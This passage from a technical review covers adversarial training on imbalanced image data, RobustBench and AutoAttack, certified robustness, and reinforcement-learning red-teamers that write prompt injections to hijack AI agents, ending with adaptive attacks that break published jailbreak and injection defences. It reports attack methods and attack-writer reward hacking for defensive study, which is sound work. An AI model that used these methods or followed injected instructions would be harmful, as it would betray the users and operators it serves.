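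Wu and colleagues also found improvements that were not real. One existing method, which rescales the network's last layer according to class size, appeared to raise robust accuracy from 29.3% to 39.1% under PGD. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was 28.2%, almost exactly that of plain adversarial training. If all of a network's scores become much larger or smaller, its answers stay the same, but the gradient that PGD follows can vanish or become much less useful, so the attack can fail even when the network is no more robust.

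Yue and colleagues took RoBal apart three years later, adding its components one at a time to plain adversarial training. The head start, usually called balanced softmax, did nearly all the work. Its loss for an attacked photograph with label y is

$$L = -\log \frac{n_y\, e^{z_y}}{\sum_i n_i\, e^{z_i}},$$

where z_i is the network's score for class i and n_i is the number of training photographs in that class. With this change alone, a small network reached 29.48% under AutoAttack. The complete RoBal reached 29.54%, took almost twice as long to train and needed almost twice the memory. Ignoring lengths raised robust accuracy under PGD from 31.9% to 34.7% but lowered it under AutoAttack from 29.5% to 28.4%. So RoBal contained a mild version of the false improvement that its own inventors had warned about.

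The published RoBal code also differed from the paper. It cut the learning rate tenfold every epoch (one pass through the training data) after the sixtieth, so the network almost stopped changing. This hid the robust overfitting, which appeared once Yue and colleagues used the paper's schedule.

Their remedy for overfitting was data augmentation, or training on randomly altered copies of the photographs, such as rotated or recoloured ones. A common recipe with 14 kinds of alteration raised the small network's best robust accuracy from 31.8% to 34.2%, and the score at the end of training from 27.0% to 33.4%. Almost none of the alterations helped alone, and three were clearly harmful. Yet a recipe with the other 11 reached 32.1%, and adding the three harmful ones raised this to 34.2%. Yue and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the variety of alterations.

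Self-distillation, which Cho and colleagues proposed in 2025, goes further for the rarest classes:

1. Build a balanced training set by repeating photographs from rare classes and dropping some from common ones. With 100 trucks and an imbalance ratio of 50, each class gets 2,500 entries, so each truck appears 25 times.
2. Train a "teacher" network adversarially on this set for a short time.
3. Train the final network on the full, uneven dataset with balanced softmax. Add a second term to the loss that rewards it for giving an attacked photograph the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one.

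In a test on 100 classes, the teacher was less robust overall than networks trained on the full dataset, but more robust on the ten rarest classes. The final network beat both. Cho and colleagues also compared the methods on CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 50:

| Method | All classes, AutoAttack | Trucks, 20-step PGD, best copy | Trucks, 20-step PGD, final copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 27.6% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
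| RoBal | 28.8% | 33.1% | 15.9% |
| Balanced softmax | 32.3% | 22.0% | 8.7% |
| Self-distillation | 34.3% | 36.9% | 36.2% |

The network in the first row had an overall robust accuracy of 27.6% but recognised only about one attacked truck in a hundred, so a overall score can conceal failure on a single class. The paper's headline improvement for rare classes, 20.3 percentage points, compares the final copies of self-distillation and RoBal. The difference between their best copies is 3.8 points, so most of that gain reflects RoBal's overfitting, which early stopping would also have prevented.

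Balanced softmax is more robust than RoBal overall but less robust on trucks, so simplifying RoBal may have caused a loss that the overall score doesn't show. This is uncertain because the truck figures come from PGD, which overestimates the robustness of networks that ignore vector lengths, as RoBal does.

Zhang and colleagues keep the loss unchanged and vary the attack instead. If ε is the usual budget and K_y is the number of times rarer class y is than the most common class, their method trains class y with the budget

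$$\varepsilon_y = \varepsilon\left[(1-\alpha) + \alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{\ln K_y}}{\text{average of }\sqrt{\ln K}}\right].$$

Averaging over all training photographs keeps the mean budget at ε. The setting α controls how unequal the budgets are. With ε = 8, α = 0.3 and a ratio of 50, the aeroplanes get a budget of 5.6 and the trucks 12.9. The budgets start at zero and grow steadily over the first 80% of training, so that the attacks don't change too abruptly while the network is still learning quickly.

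Developers can combine this method with others. At a ratio of 100, Zhang and colleagues added it to balanced softmax with augmentation. Robust accuracy under PGD rose from 34.9% to 39.3% over all ten classes and from 26.4% to 32.3% over the eight rarest, while accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 75.1% to 73.5%. When they added it to plain adversarial training, robust accuracy on the eight rarest classes rose less, from 10.9% to 13.7%. Under AutoAttack, balanced softmax improved from 34.6% to 37.5% at a ratio of 50, but another base method, which disturbs the network's weights during training, gained only 0.1 points overall.

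### How realistic are the rare classes?

A hundred trucks picked at random from 5,000 are ordinary trucks with correct labels. Real classes are often rare for reasons that can also affect their labels. For example, a new malware family has few examples because analysts have only just found it, and they may not agree on what belongs to it. A wrong label also matters more in a class of 100 than in a class of 5,000. The experiments don't test this combination of few examples and unreliable labels.

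In these experiments, the developer also knows the exact class sizes, which all four methods use. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these may be unknown in practice. Factors other than class size also make a class vulnerable. Yue and colleagues found that cats were the least robust class in the uneven CIFAR-10, even though they have the fourth-largest number of photographs.

The balanced test set counts an error on a truck as heavily as an error on an aeroplane. If a product sees 50 aeroplanes for every truck, a method that is more accurate on trucks but slightly less accurate on aeroplanes could make more errors in total. That method may still be the right choice, as it often is when the rare class is malware, but the operator has to decide based on how much harm each kind of error does.

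Rebalancing can't replace missing data. On CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 50, the rarest classes have about ten photographs each. Robust accuracy on those classes under PGD was 5.2% with self-distillation and 4.2% with balanced softmax. The experiments are good evidence that plain adversarial training performs poorly on rare classes and that fairly simple changes help. The percentages are specific to small photographs and to this way of removing them from the training set.

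### More attacks, but perhaps a weaker agent

Variety may matter just as much in the attacks that an automated red-teamer collects for training an AI agent. The PIPETTE comparison by He and colleagues used two red-teamers, RL-Hammer (Wen and colleagues, 2025) and PISmith (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026). Both use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections.

The tools attacked simulated tasks from AgentDyn, a collection of shopping, software and daily-life tasks for agents. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of 560 tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% of the tasks and produced 4,282 successful attacks, although it made twice as many attempts. He and colleagues then trained a separate copy of the agent on each set of attacks and tested both copies on 40 tasks from another collection,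 AgentDojo. They used one static attack and two adaptive searches with about 250 attempts per task, and counted failures under the most successful of the three. They repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with supervised examples in place of reinforcement learning. The last column below shows the results for their own red-teamer, PIPETTE-Red.

| Agent and training method | Hijacked after RL-Hammer's attacks | After PISmith's attacks | After PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
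|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised examples | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised examples | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

The difference between 19 and 11 could be chance. If the two agents were equally vulnerable, a gap of eight or more in either direction would still occur about 11% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. That test treats the two sets of tasks as unrelated, but both agents faced the same 40. A task-by-task comparison would be more informative, but He and colleagues give only totals. The probability of so large a gap by chance would be under 1% if the second agent failed on the same 11 tasks as the first plus eight others, and 20% if the two agents never failed on the same task.

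PISmith's attacks produced the weaker agent in three of the four setups, but this is weak evidence that training against a more successful red-teamer produces a weaker agent. The difference was only one or two tasks in two of those three setups, and four coin tosses give three or more heads 31% of the time. The study also reports only one agent per setup, so nobody can tell how much the result would vary if the training were repeated. It does show that thousands of extra attacks brought no visible benefit, which is surprising.

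He and colleagues chose 40 tasks on which static attacks had already succeeded against the undefended Qwen3-4B, so the failure rates come from a stress test and would probably be lower across all tasks.

### Why the attacks become repetitive

Both tools use an algorithm that makes a group of attempts at one task and compares them with each other. An attempt that succeeds has a reward r of 1, and one that fails has a reward of 0. Its advantage is

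$$A = \frac{r - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}},$$

and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. PISmith uses groups of 16. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, its advantage is +3.9 and each failure's is −0.26. The attack writer therefore moves strongly towards the one text that worked. Its next attempts resemble that text, and this makes it less likely to find anything else. Once all 16 attempts are practically the same, they succeed or fail together, every advantage is zero, and learning stops.

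Yin and colleagues built PISmith to prevent this collapse. It rewards randomness in word choice whenever that randomness falls below a set level, and it multiplies the advantage of rare successes. Both corrections are strongest when nearly every attempt fails, and they fade as the success rate rises. This suits PISmith's original purpose of finding out whether a defence can be broken at all. A developer who wants training data needs the search to continue after the first success, but by then the incentive to explore has mostly gone.

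RL-Hammer can reward attacks for being worded differently from other attacks. The RL-Hammer paper reports that the attack writer earned this reward by changing capital letters, rephrasing, or adding irrelevant text at the start, while still using the same trick.

He and colleagues therefore measured how much the attacks varied in technique, ignoring their wording. A language model describes how each successful attack diverts the agent, for example by pretending the user's task is already finished. A program turns these descriptions into lists of numbers and finds 32 basic techniques that can be combined to reproduce them. To judge a new attack, the program picks the most relevant of these techniques, and a second language model rates how fully they explain the attack. This rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is the attack's explainability score.

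If a tool keeps discovering new techniques, its collection of techniques should explain unfamiliar attacks increasingly well. RL-Hammer's score on a set of unseen attacks levelled off at about 0.20 for Qwen3-4B and 0.35 for Llama-3.1-8B. PISmith's score stagnated or fell after the first 50 of 250 training steps. Nobody has checked the grading model against human judgement, so the trends are more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

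### A reward for new techniques

PIPETTE-Red adds this measurement to the reward. A successful attack earns a bonus of 1 minus its explainability score, so an attack that known techniques explain almost completely (0.9) earns 0.1, and a mostly new one (0.2) earns 0.8. A failed attack earns no bonus, which removes the incentive to write strange but useless text. The program updates its list of techniques every 25 steps so that the attack writer can't find one new trick and collect the bonus for it indefinitely. The list keeps older techniques, so returning to one of them earns little bonus. OpenAI's GPT-Red seeks variety differently, by setting its attacker against many defending models.

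PIPETTE-Red scored about 0.60 and 0.77 on the unseen attacks for the two models. PIPETTE-Red also broke the most training tasks and produced the strongest agent in all four setups. With reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B, the agent trained on its attacks was hijacked on 8 tasks, compared with 19 for the agent trained on PISmith's attacks. A difference that large would happen by chance only about 2% of the time.

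Variety is a plausible reason for the improvement, and it matches what Yue and colleagues saw with photographs. But PIPETTE-Red also collected more attacks than the other tools, and at each step it worked on 12 tasks with six attempts each, while the others worked on four tasks with many more attempts. Spreading attempts over more tasks could increase robustness without any bonus. He and colleagues say they haven't shown that low variety is the only cause. A cleaner test would train agents on equally large samples from a single red-teamer, some varied and some repetitive.

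### Keeping the agent useful

Training on a varied collection of attacks can still reduce benign utility. After supervised training on PIPETTE-Red's attacks, Llama-3.1-8B completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, down from 39. Reinforcement learning with a single reward for the whole task raised this to 34. But an agent that ignores an injection and then gives up before finishing the task gets zero reward, the same as an agent that obeys the attacker, so the reward doesn't distinguish between the two mistakes.

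PIPETTE's own training procedure gives the agent more specific feedback:

1. **Practise two checks.** The agent first learns to ask, before each action, whether the latest tool output contains any instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request. It learns from 384 examples that the original model wrote itself.
2. **Reward the outcome and the checks.** The agent then works through attacked tasks, with ordinary ones making up a quarter of the mix. It earns the reward for the whole task and a smaller one for carrying out the checks.
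3. **Grade each word.** The developer knows where the injection is and can compute how likely each word of the agent's response would be after a hint to ignore the injection and after a hint to obey it. The grade is the logarithm of the ratio. If a word has a probability of 60% after the first hint and 10% after the second, the grade is ln 6, or about 1.8, and training makes the word more likely.

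The hints exist only during training. The agent does not receive them when it writes its response, so it has to learn to behave as if it had received the first hint.

He and colleagues added these parts one at a time for Qwen3-4B and tested each version on 420 tasks with one static attack:

| Version | ASR, one attempt | User's task completed under attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
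| No adversarial training | 46.2% | 31.9% | 60 of 97 |
| Outcome reward only | 3.6% | 45.5% | 58 of 97 |
| With the two checks | 2.4% | 56.9% | 59 of 97 |
| With the two checks and word grades | 1.4% | 58.1% | 63 of 97 |

The outcome reward accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks. The checks made the agent much better at finishing its tasks under attack. The evidence for the word grades is weaker, since their main benefit was completing four more of the 97 ordinary tasks. Llama-3.1-8B completed 40 ordinary tasks after the full procedure, one more than before adversarial training, so at least the large loss from supervised training had disappeared.

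### Results under static and adaptive attack

After the full procedure, static attacks rarely succeeded. On AgentDojo, with one attempt per case, the average attack success rate across five kinds of attack fell from 33.3% to 0.5% for Qwen3-4B, from 13.5% to 0.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17.7% to 0.5% for Qwen3.6-27B and from 47.3% to 2.2% for GPT-OSS-20B. On another benchmark with different tasks, all four averages were below 2%.

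But static attacks could hardly tell PIPETTE from earlier training methods. SecOPD, which trains an agent to act on contaminated data as it would on clean data, also had an average ASR of 0.5% on Qwen3.6-27B. The stronger of the two adaptive searches, with up to 248 attempts per task, separated them:

| Model | No additional training | Earlier method | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 (Meta-SecAlign) | 1 of 40 |
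| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 of 40 | 12 of 40 (SecOPD) | 2 of 40 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37 of 40 | none tested | 4 of 40 |

PIPETTE's advantage over SecOPD is too large to put down to chance. Its advantage over Meta-SecAlign, which trains on preference pairs, could be due to chance, because a difference of 5 to 1 would occur about 20% of the time between equally robust agents. PIPETTE also lowered the number of user tasks that the Qwen3.6-27B agent completed under adaptive attack, from 39 of 40 before the training to 36.

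The test tasks were new to the agents, but parts of them were familiar. AgentDyn extends AgentDojo, so the two share tools for email, calendars and banking, and some of the attackers' goals are similar, such as transferring money to the attacker's account.

PIPETTE does its red-teaming once, against the original model. A second round would look for weaknesses found only in the trained agent, but He and colleagues suspect that this round would be hard to start, because their red-teamer learns from its successes and might have too few against the trained agent.

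## What robustness benchmarks measure and leave out

A robustness benchmark tests every model with the same inputs, attacks and scoring, so an operator can compare two models directly. This is hard with controlled experiments because each uses its own networks and training data. But a benchmark score applies only to the test conditions, and a product usually faces different ones.

### How RobustBench ranks classifiers

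RobustBench keeps public leaderboards for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. It assumes an attacker who knows everything about the model. On the main leaderboards, where pixel values run from 0 to 255, the attacker may change each value by at most 8 for the CIFAR datasets and 4 for ImageNet.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) restricts entry to models that generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same answer to the same image, and do not run an optimisation procedure while answering. Defences that fail these conditions often make gradient-based attacks fail without making the model much more robust. The organisers also run the standard test themselves instead of relying on the developer's result.

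That test is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in order:

1. **PGD on the usual loss.** The attack adjusts its own step size, so nobody has to tune it.
2. **PGD on a second loss.** This loss doesn't depend on how large the model's scores are.
3. **FAB.** This attack looks for the smallest change that turns the answer into a chosen wrong one.
4. **Square Attack.** This black-box attack tries random changes to square patches and keeps those that help.

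Each attack runs only on images for which the earlier attacks failed, so an image counts as robust only if all four fail. In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues with 50 photographs, the model classified 46 correctly. The first attack made it misclassify 19 of those, and the second made it misclassify one of the remaining 27, which left 26, or 52% of the original 50. A simple PGD attack had left 58%.

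The second loss catches the kind of false improvement that Wu and colleagues found in a method that rescales a network's last layer. If z_y is the score of the correct class and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, L = −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves L at −0.5 but makes the usual loss almost perfectly flat.

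Square Attack can also reveal when gradient-based attacks have overestimated robustness. An attacker who can use gradients should do at least as well as one who can't, so AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks. One defence that triggered the warning had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack measured 18.5%, and repeating Square Attack from 30 starting points lowered that to 7.4%.

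The leaderboard therefore lists both the AutoAttack score and the lowest score that any known attack has produced, and it ranks models by the lower one. For example, MeanSparse, a method that modifies an already trained network, appeared to raise the robust accuracy of the leading CIFAR-10 network from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack adapted to MeanSparse cut the score to 73.10%, so the modified network ranks second, behind the original.

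### What a score of 70% means

In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered photographs. The ordinary network listed for comparison had 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The best robust accuracy was 42.66% on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard and 59.68% on ImageNet.

The ImageNet figure is lower than the best published result. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reported beating the previous record by 11.4 points, which implies a score of about 71%, but RobustBench doesn't list the model. The newest models on its list date from 2024. When the software index Ecosyste.ms checked RobustBench's code in August 2025, it had last been changed in March.

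A score of 70% on CIFAR-10 means that the model classified 7,000 of the 10,000 test photographs correctly and that no attack in the test found a change within the budget that made it misclassify any of them. The score is not the share of attacks the model stops, because an attacker who can choose the photograph will choose one of the other 3,000, several hundred of which the model gets wrong without any attack. The score also doesn't measure robustness to larger changes, rotated photographs or stickers on the object.

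The 7,000 photographs are not proven safe either, because a stronger attack might succeed on some of them. AutoAttack is much harder to pass than a single attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a model had 51.31% robust accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a separately designed attack produced about the same scores as AutoAttack, which suggests that AutoAttack often comes close to the true robust accuracy. But it can still miss weaknesses. Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART*, a review of robustness testing, that another attack did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

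*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes that nearly all ordinary classifiers fall below 10% accuracy under AutoAttack, so the test can hardly distinguish between them. The paper also cites earlier criticism that AutoAttack's changes are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. If a product has a filter that detects such changes, the model's score may understate how well the whole system is protected, at least until attackers learn to avoid the filter.

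Small differences in rank on RobustBench mean little. It evaluates ImageNet models on 5,000 photographs, so the leader's 0.12-point advantage over second place is a difference of six photographs. Rank also depends on network size and the amount of training data, not just the training method. One method scored 67.31% on CIFAR-10 with a medium-sized network and 20 million synthetic images, and 70.69% with a larger network and 50 million.

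Although CIFAR-10 has the same number of photographs of each class, Croce and colleagues found that robust accuracy varied widely by class and was especially low for deer. More robust models generally had smaller differences between classes, but some training methods increased them.

### The accuracy cost that papers leave out

RobustBench lists each model's clean accuracy, but a reader also needs to know how accurate the model would have been without adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. It first uses the best ordinary model on record for each dataset, then a model with the same or a similar architecture, and finally only exact matches. The table gives the mean loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

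| Leaderboard | Robust models | Loss against best ordinary model | Loss against same or similar architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit per pixel | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, limit on total change | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, limit per pixel | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, limit per pixel | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

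The total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, can be at most 0.5 when pixel values range from 0 to 1.

The figure of 17.5 points is probably too high, because Bunzel appears to compare some CIFAR-100 models with a baseline from CIFAR-10, a much easier task. Bunzel places one CIFAR-100 model, with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its baseline, which implies a baseline of 95.34%. That is exactly the accuracy Bunzel gives for the substitute architecture on CIFAR-10. The largest loss in the same comparison implies the same baseline. An ordinary network of a related design gets 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the first model's loss only 5.6 points. The exact matches seem free of this mistake, so 4 to 14 points is the more credible range.

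Even exact matches may understate the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because Bunzel took the baselines from published results, many of which used older training recipes than the robust models did. A better recipe would probably make the ordinary network more accurate too. The best comparison is between the same network trained with and without attacks. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) made this comparison for three ImageNet networks and estimated that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by about 10%. The ordinary versions have about 8 to 9 percentage points higher clean accuracy than the robust versions listed on RobustBench.

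Few papers include such a comparison, though Bunzel doesn't blame dishonesty. Researchers in this field usually compare a new robust model with earlier robust models, often use architectures that are uncommon on ordinary accuracy leaderboards, and sometimes train on extra data, so the fair baseline is unclear. Theory doesn't settle how much accuracy a robust model has to lose, so an operator needs the measured figure.

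Comparing models with the same architecture isolates the effect of adversarial training, but an operator can choose any architecture, so the best ordinary model is also a relevant baseline. On clean CIFAR-10 photographs, the best model on RobustBench is 1.1 points less accurate than the ordinary network listed there and 5.8 points less accurate than the best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison, which scores 99.5%.

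This changes how common attacks must be before the robust model makes fewer errors. Suppose every error costs the same and every attack on an ordinary model succeeds. If a is the share of inputs that are attacked, the robust model breaks even with the 99.5% model when

$$5.8\,(1-a) = 73.7\,a,$$

which gives a = 7.3%. Against the ordinary network on the leaderboard, the break-even point is 1.5%. A successful attack often costs far more than an ordinary mistake, which lowers both figures.

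### Do scores survive changed conditions?

RobustBench tests a model on photographs similar to its training data and normally uses the same kind of attack budget as in training. Li, Wang and colleagues changed both conditions in *OODRobustBench* (2023). They tested 706 robust models on 23 kinds of shifted data, such as photographs from other sources or with added noise, and on six kinds of attack not used in training. Robustness often fell sharply. Scores under the new conditions tended to rise roughly linearly with scores under the usual ones. Extending that line, the researchers concluded that existing methods were unlikely to reach high robustness on shifted data.

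Croce and colleagues had already found a positive correlation on three variants of CIFAR-10. So the leaderboard is useful for choosing between models even if the operator's data differ somewhat from the benchmark's, but the model will probably score lower on those data than its published score.

Adversarially trained networks can do worse than ordinary ones on image changes that no attacker designed. In a test by Croce and colleagues on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with heavy simulated fog, an ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained networks managed 22.0% to 38.8%. Adversarial training does improve average accuracy on CIFAR-10 across many kinds of corruption. But on the ImageNet leaderboard for corruptions, a network trained against small pixel changes scores 36.1%, compared with 39.5% for an ordinary network of a somewhat different design.

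The results are worse when the attacker can choose among several kinds of attack. Talluri describes MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. When each model faced the attack that hurt it most, its accuracy was below random guessing. This worst case depends heavily on the strongest settings, some of which may be stronger than a real attacker could use. Still, the result shows that a good average across attack types is weak evidence of how a model will perform against the worst one.

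In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026), Reznik, Sipper and colleagues dropped the pixel budget. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures to which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently assigned different labels, such as lion and race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

Each of the four classifiers used to make the pictures agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures designed around it. The design forces the average to be 50%, because the two classifiers used for each picture always choose opposite labels and exactly one of them agrees with the person. Rates near 50% are therefore not evidence that the classifiers match people poorly. The experiment could still have shown that one classifier was much closer to people than the others, but it found no such difference.

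The stronger evidence comes from 17 other RobustBench models that were not used to make the pictures. Their labels matched people's 67.3% of the time on average, while two people's labels matched each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were chosen to be difficult for robust classifiers, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs. But it suggests that a model can be robust to small pixel changes and still separate two categories differently from people.

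### Proofs instead of attacks

Certified robustness means there is a proof that no change within the budget alters the model's answer to a given input. Certificates give a lower limit on robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper limit.

One method, interval bound propagation, calculates the range of values that each part of the network can take. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, and the attacker can move a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The result lies between 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. The method calculates such ranges through every layer. If the predicted class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest possible score, no allowed change can alter the answer. The ranges tend to become too wide in deep networks, because the calculation lets every unit reach its extreme at once even when no single input could cause that. Developers therefore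 need to train networks specifically for this method and usually keep them fairly small.

A second method, randomised smoothing, works with almost any network. The program adds random noise to many copies of the input, lets the network classify each copy, and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the top answer gets at least a share p₁ of the votes, and the runner-up gets at most p₂, the answer cannot change as long as the total change stays below

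$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right).$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, r is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32. The program estimates the vote shares from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. It also covers only fairly small changes. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, and changing each of them by 1.5 on the scale of 0 to 255 reaches the limit of 0.32, whereas RobustBench allows changes of up to 8 per pixel on the same scale.

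Certificates are useful because a new attack can't overturn them. One CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has a proved robust accuracy of 32.24% and scores 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a point. The leaderboard's top model scores 73.71%, but that is only an upper limit on its robust accuracy. However, the certified model classifies just 44.73% of unaltered photographs correctly, so very few operators would choose it.

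Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, mainly because a certificate proves that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. For example, a classifier that calls every image a cat has a certificate for every input. An attacked image can also have a certificate, which then proves that the wrong answer is stable.

This objection doesn't affect certified accuracy on a benchmark, where the correct labels are known and only correct answers count. In a product, nobody knows the correct label in advance, but a certificate is still useful if we know the limit on how much an attacker can change an image. If an incoming image has a certificate for changes up to r, and that limit is less than r, the original image would have received the same answer. The model may still be wrong, but the attacker didn't cause the error.

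The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the budget is realistic. Cullen and colleagues point out that certificates for small pixel changes are unlikely to cover rotated or shifted images, and nothing forces an attacker to stay within r. They also warn that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where to search for successful attacks, and that a word like "guaranteed" may lead operators to drop other protections. The software that produces the proofs can also have errors. Talluri mentions a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established verification programs.

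Certificates make the most sense where the perturbation budget has a physical or technical basis, such as the known error range of a sensor. They aren't yet very useful for an AI agent that reads email, because text has no natural ε.

### A benchmark for agents

Agent benchmarks use a list of attacks instead of a mathematical budget. In AgentDojo, published in 2024, an agent works in simulated email, banking, travel and messaging services. The benchmark has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 629 attack cases, each of which combines a user task with an attacker's goal. The attack text is placed in something the agent reads during the task. After a bill-paying task, for example, a program checks the simulated accounts to see whether the bill was paid and whether any money went to the attacker.

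The results include benign utility (the share of user tasks completed without an attack), the share completed under attack, and the attack success rate. These measures have to be read together, because an agent that can't operate the banking tool can't send money to an attacker and so gets a good security score. According to Talluri, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed 69% of user tasks without an attack and 45% with one. Successful attacks account for only part of that 24-point drop, since an injection can also distract an agent without getting it to do what the attacker wants.

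Newer training methods have nearly solved the static version of the test, so its scores can hide large differences between agents. Two of the agents that He and colleagues compared had the same low attack success rate on AgentDojo but failed at very different rates under adaptive attack.

One successful attack from a fixed list proves that a weakness exists, but if every attack fails, the system may still have weaknesses that the list doesn't test. If an agent resists all 629 cases, its true failure rate on similar cases is probably below about 0.5%, but a real attacker isn't limited to similar cases. Even that estimate is optimistic, since many cases share the same attacker's goal and wording. The cases are also public, so developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident.

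### What fixed tests do well

Inflated scores were a serious problem in robustness research before the field had a common test. Talluri reports that when the inventors of AutoAttack retested more than 50 defended models, all but one had lower robust accuracy than their developers had reported, often by more than 10 points. With a common test, a developer can no longer get a high rank simply by choosing a weak attack.

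A shared test also lets researchers measure progress. The network from Mądry and colleagues' 2017 paper scores 44.04% on RobustBench, and the current leader scores 73.71% against the same attacks and perturbation budget. The 2017 paper's own estimate of its network's score was less than two points too high. Anyone can repeat such a check because RobustBench publishes the code and many of the models.

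Operators may find benchmarks most useful for catching regressions, which are cases that an agent handled correctly before an update and fails after it. Suppose an agent fails 6 of AgentDojo's 629 cases and a new version fails 19. If the cases were independent, a difference that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so the operator has good reason to hold back the update and examine the new failures. This comparison is useful even if a determined attacker could defeat both versions, as long as the developer hasn't trained the new version on the test cases.

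## What happens when defences are retested by attackers who adapt

Researchers have broken each other's published defences for most of the field's history. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine image defences from a single conference and defeated seven, which had made gradient-based attacks fail without making the networks robust. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen of the newer defences they tried, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). *TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports their conclusion that a tester must know how the defence works and be free to adapt the attack to it. Adversarial training in the style of Mądry and colleagues withstood such tests, but it doesn't protect against threat models other than the one used in training.

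### Twelve defences for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most.

Three of the defences rely on wording added to the model's instructions, three on training, four on a separate filter that looks for attacks, and two on a secret that the attacker supposedly doesn't know. The researchers used four families of attack:

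- **Gradients.** A program uses the model's internals to choose which words to replace. This is the closest equivalent of PGD, but it is unreliable for text, and the researchers used it on only one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning.** An attack-writing model reads the published description of the defence, tries an attack, sees the response and a score, and revises. Each case got 32 sessions of five attempts, and training made the better attempts more likely.
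- **Search.** One language model rewrites earlier attempts, and another grades how close each came to success. The program keeps a varied pool of the best ones and stops after 800 attempts per case.
- **People.** More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work, so the success rates can't be used to rank the defences.

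### The three trained defences

Circuit Breakers is a defence against jailbreaks. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in 100% of cases on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

StruQ trains a model to treat retrieved text as data instead of instructions. In this test, an attack succeeded if it made the model print a fixed phrase instead of answering the user, and the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in every case tested. The attack-writing model also raised its score by repeating the phrase many times, which did not reveal a real weakness, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

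Meta-SecAlign, which trains on preference pairs, was the only one of the three tested as an agent. Its developers had reported a 2% ASR on AgentDojo's static attacks. Nasr and colleagues ran their search on 80 AgentDojo cases, and also on Llama-3.3-70B, the model from which the developers had made Meta-SecAlign:

| Model | ASR, static attack | ASR, search with up to 800 attempts | Median attempts to first success |
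|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |

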